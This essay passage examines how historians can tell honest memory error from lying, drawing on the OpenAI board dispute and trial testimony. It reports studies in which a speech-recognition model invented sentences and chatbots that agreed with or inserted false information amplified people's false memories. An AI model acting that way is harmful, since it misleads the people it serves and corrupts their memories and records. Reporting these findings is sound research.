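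A recording can correct later errors only if someone consults it. Ockert describes the news coverage when the brewery her father had founded closed in 2019. Some articles drew on interviews he had recorded for an archive, but at least one article still got details wrong. She worried that a graduate student twenty years later might trust that article because it was in print and never consult the interviews.

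Software now makes recording and transcribing interviews much cheaper, but it can add errors. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech-recognition program, Whisper, and found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. These inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, and elderly people often pause when trying to remember something. Newer programs may do better, but an invented sentence is harder to spot than a garbled one because it reads smoothly. Anyone who relies on a particular sentence should check it against the recording.

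A chatbot that conducts the interview could do more damage, because it can change the memory as well as the transcript. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked most of them questions about it, some of which were misleading. One group talked to a chatbot that agreed with their wrong answers and elaborated on them. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned in this way, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a written survey. The false memories were still there a week later.

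The researchers wrote the misleading questions and set the chatbot to agree, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot asking neutral questions would do the same. But a human interviewer who says "Yes, and that must have been at the Rosewood" is making the same mistake. *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), from members of the same group, found that people who discussed an article with a chatbot that slipped in false information formed more false memories than people who read a misleading summary. A chatbot that collects recollections of AI history should therefore ask a fixed list of open questions, offer no facts and no agreement, and save everything it says.

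## Can honest error be told from self-serving revision or lying?

Documents can show that a recollection is wrong, but they seldom show why. To judge the cause, historians and lawyers consider circumstances such as whom the errors favour, when the speaker first told the story, what they had read beforehand, what they admit and how they respond to correction.

### Counting errors in each direction

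If a person's errors are honest and unbiased, about half should make the person look better and half worse. Suppose a historian finds ten errors in someone's interviews. There are 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) equally likely combinations of favourable and unfavourable errors. Of these, 45 have exactly eight errors that favour the speaker, 10 have nine, and one has all ten. The chance of eight or more is 56 in 1,024, or about 5%.

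If eight or more of a person's ten errors favour them, that suggests bias, but it can also happen by chance. Among twenty people with unbiased memories and ten errors each, there is about a two in three chance that at least one would get such a result. The count can also miss real bias. Someone whose errors favoured them 70% of the time would reach eight out of ten only 38% of the time. These odds apply only if the errors are independent, and a person who misdates one dinner may misdate three later events as a result.

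Even a clear pattern of self-serving errors can't show whether someone revised the past unknowingly or lied. In the experiments on splitting money, people who misremembered how stingy they had been erred in the same direction as a liar would have. Such errors may not even have a motive, because people remember their own share of joint work more easily than anyone else's.

The calculation fails if an opponent chose the errors. A person who has made twenty flattering errors and twenty unflattering ones shows no bias, but an opposing lawyer can list only ten of the flattering ones. Opposing lawyers exposed most of the known errors in Musk's and Brockman's testimony, so the calculation doesn't work for them.

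Ilya Sutskever's case against Sam Altman has the same weakness. Before OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Sutskever sent three of its members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said they had asked him for supporting screenshots and that most or all of these came from Mira Murati. He hadn't spoken to several other people the memo named because it "didn't occur" to him. The memo may be right about Altman, but its examples aren't a fair sample of what Altman said.

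A fair count of errors would start with a whole interview, chosen before anyone knew which of its claims were wrong. One person would list every claim that can be verified and decide which kind of error in each would flatter the speaker. Someone else would then check the claims.

### Did the story come before the motive?

American courts generally don't let lawyers support a witness's testimony by showing that the witness has said the same thing before, since people can repeat a lie. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the other side suggests that a witness recently invented a story or has acquired a motive to lie. The jury may then hear an earlier consistent statement and treat it as evidence that the story is true.

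In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a witness's earlier consistent statement can be used to rebut an alleged motive to lie only if it was made before that motive arose. The defence argued that a child had accused her father because she wanted to live with her mother. Prosecutors called six witnesses who had heard the accusation from her, but she had spoken to them after that motive would have arisen. Since 2014, the federal evidence rule has also let lawyers use consistent statements to answer other attacks on a witness, such as a charge of faulty memory.

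The decision assumes that nobody can tailor a story to an interest they don't have yet. But an early statement may still be an honest error, and it is often hard to say when a motive began. Musk, for example, was telling the story of Larry Page's insult before he first sued OpenAI in February 2024 (the date given by Heath, 2026, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). But he could already have been trying to discredit OpenAI, because he had complained about it publicly and started a rival company.

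The board's reason for firing Altman raises the same problem. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors who fired him, gave a similar reason on a podcast in 2024 and in her testimony. The board accused Altman of dishonesty before OpenAI's staff revolted, so the directors didn't make up the charge in response to the revolt, but they already had a decision to justify when they announced it.

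### What had the speaker read?

A false statement is harder to excuse if the speaker has just read the correct record. But the historian needs evidence that the speaker read it, not merely received it. Altman's email shows that Musk had the term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit company in 2018, but not how much of it he read.

Testimony can also change innocently because a witness has read the record. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, Musk's former contact with OpenAI, recalled messages at the trial that she hadn't recalled in her deposition. She explained that she had since reviewed documents many times. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told her, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered."

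Eddy had grounds for suspicion, because Zilis has close ties to Musk and his lawyers were representing her. But anyone who studies their old messages for weeks will give fuller answers afterwards. Zilis was more careful about another exchange, in which she had texted Musk about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. She could see the text in front of her, but said, "It's not in my neurons." A witness who separates what she remembers from what she can read lets the jury know that the document is the evidence and that she can add nothing to it.

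### Admissions and corrections

Accounts are usually more believable when they include something that embarrasses the speaker. Under questioning by Eddy, Sutskever conceded that he hadn't known whether Altman supported a safety review of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. The admission weakened his own memo, and he didn't claim to have had doubts all along.

An embarrassing admission is evidence of honesty only if it goes against the speaker's interests. Musk called himself a fool on the witness stand, which sounds like an admission but supports his claim that his partners swindled him. A speaker can also admit something small to make a larger claim more convincing.

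How a person responds to correction is also informative, but less than it seems, because a liar may concede when shown a document and an honest person may refuse to. The LessWrong commenter who reread old Facebook messages and corrected their own posts was clearly trying to be accurate. But Niels Bohr wrongly insisted that he couldn't have worked on his model of the atom without a particular formula, and nobody thinks he was lying. Howard Hoffman refused to accept a museum's caption and was right. A historian should therefore look at how the speaker responds to good evidence, and be wary of someone who agrees to everything.

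### Watching and listening

Research suggests that a witness's manner is a poor guide to their honesty. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe people, correctly identifying 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and other professionals did little better than students.

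Most of these experiments asked participants to judge strangers who had little to lose, so someone who knows the speaker well, or is watching a witness with billions of dollars at stake, might detect lies better. But the participants' task was easier in one respect, because they only had to separate lies from truths. A historian also has to separate lies from sincere mistakes, and a person who believes a false memory has no reason to look nervous.

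People discover lies more often through later information than by watching the liar. Park and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked students to describe a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. These answers were also recollections, and they leave out lies the students never discovered.

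Confidence is also a poor guide, particularly when the speaker has told the story many times. In the ten-year study of memories of 11 September, more confident people were hardly more consistent. Shaw and McClure (1996) staged an incident and questioned the witnesses repeatedly over several weeks. The witnesses became more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) staged a theft and told some of the witnesses to rehearse for cross-examination. Rehearsing raised their confidence, especially if they had identified the wrong person.

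Most founders of OpenAI had told their stories for years and prepared with lawyers before they testified, so their confidence in court is weak evidence that they were right.

### Did Helen Toner favour a merger with Anthropic?

After firing Altman, the remaining directors held brief talks about merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever and Toner, who were both on the board, disagree about who supported the idea.

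| Question | Sutskever's deposition | Toner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made contact? | He didn't know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her | She didn't arrange the board's call with Anthropic |
| Did the other directors support a merger? | They were "a lot more supportive" than he was | They were not supportive |
| What did Toner think? | As he recalled, she was "the most supportive" | It was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" |

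Toner gave her first two answers in a post on X after the deposition became public. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes the post, in which she wrote, "This part is false." The article also says that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, which overstates the conflict between their accounts. He testified that she told the other directors about the proposal on a call that weekend, but he left open who had started it.

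Toner's third answer comes from video testimony shown to the jury (Field and Lopatto, 2026). *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that the jury heard from two former directors on 7 May 2026, so the video was apparently played that day. But Heath lists Toner among the witnesses who gave depositions in 2025, so the video doesn't show what she remembered in 2026. It may have been recorded before Sutskever's deposition, in which case she wasn't softening her denial.

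Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he confirmed the meeting with Anthropic and said he was "not excited" about a merger. In his deposition, he had said he was "very unhappy" about it. The report doesn't mention Toner's attitude.

Press reports from the week of the talks help resolve only part of the dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter and said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined both offers. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* described the merger as part of an attempt to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Both reports say the board approached Anthropic, whereas Sutskever said at one point that "they reached out with a proposal". Neither report shows that Toner made the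 approach. Sutskever also remembered Anthropic's leaders being excited before they raised practical obstacles, which is compatible with their eventually declining.

Both witnesses have an interest in their own version. Sutskever held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He later regretted his part in firing Altman, and in his version he was the director who resisted handing the company to a rival. Toner had co-written a paper in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, and Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had also supported removing her from the board at some point.

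Toner had reason to play down any enthusiasm, because it would strengthen the suspicion that she favored Anthropic. Earlier in the deposition, Eddy had asked Sutskever about links between Toner, Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and the Amodeis. None of this shows that either of them distorted the truth.

The other tests don't settle it either. Two or three disputed points are too few to show a pattern. Toner and Sutskever both had a stake in the matter from the first weekend, and no public message from either dates from before then. Both have also made awkward admissions. Toner acknowledges that she considered the merger, and Sutskever acknowledges that he didn't know who had proposed it.

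Eddy's questions may explain some of the conflict. When she asked whether any director had advocated the merger, Sutskever said he didn't remember definitively. She then asked who had struck him as *most* supportive, and he named Toner. Someone can be the most supportive member of a group without being very supportive, and a witness who remembers little can still answer such a question with a name. Sutskever's memory was also vague on other points. When asked whether he had left OpenAI in May 2024, he said he didn't remember but that it sounded "within the range".

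Most likely, the two of them mean different things by "support". Toner was willing to discuss a merger, and that could easily have looked like approval to someone who hated the idea. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain her claim that she didn't arrange the call. Messages setting up the call could settle that. It is harder to establish what the directors thought of the merger, though the other two directors, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and the people from Anthropic could say what they remember.

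### How charitable should a historian be?

Honest error is common, and people are bad at recognising lies, so a historian who readily accuses participants of lying will sometimes accuse honest people. The accusations would also fall more often on candid participants, because someone who has published essays, given interviews and handed over emails is much easier to catch in a contradiction than someone who has said nothing. If candid participants see this, they may stop giving interviews, and historians would lose the sources they most need.

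But charitable interpretations can also protect powerful people from scrutiny. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", which kept the board from acting for years. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Axios reported that Altman told the jury he believes he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

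Accepting each explanation separately can go wrong, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an executive explains six incidents, and each explanation has a 70% chance of being true. A director who considers them one at a time will accept all six. But if the explanations are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 12% (0.7 to the power of 6). Heath reports that McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal, but the calculation doesn't apply to them directly. Some of the evidence came through the same colleague, so the incidents weren't fully independent, and the directors were looking for a pattern by then.

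Toner said the directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". That conclusion doesn't require proof that he lied on any particular occasion. A historian can likewise stop relying on a witness's unsupported claims without deciding whether the witness believes them.

Powerful people can also influence which evidence the public sees. After Altman returned, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate his dismissal, and the review blamed a "breakdown in trust", which doesn't identify who was at fault. Zilis testified that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened. She isn't a neutral witness, but the firm did interview Sutskever within months of the events. A record of that interview might show how he described Toner's attitude before Musk sued anyone, or at least long before a lawyer asked him to rank the directors.
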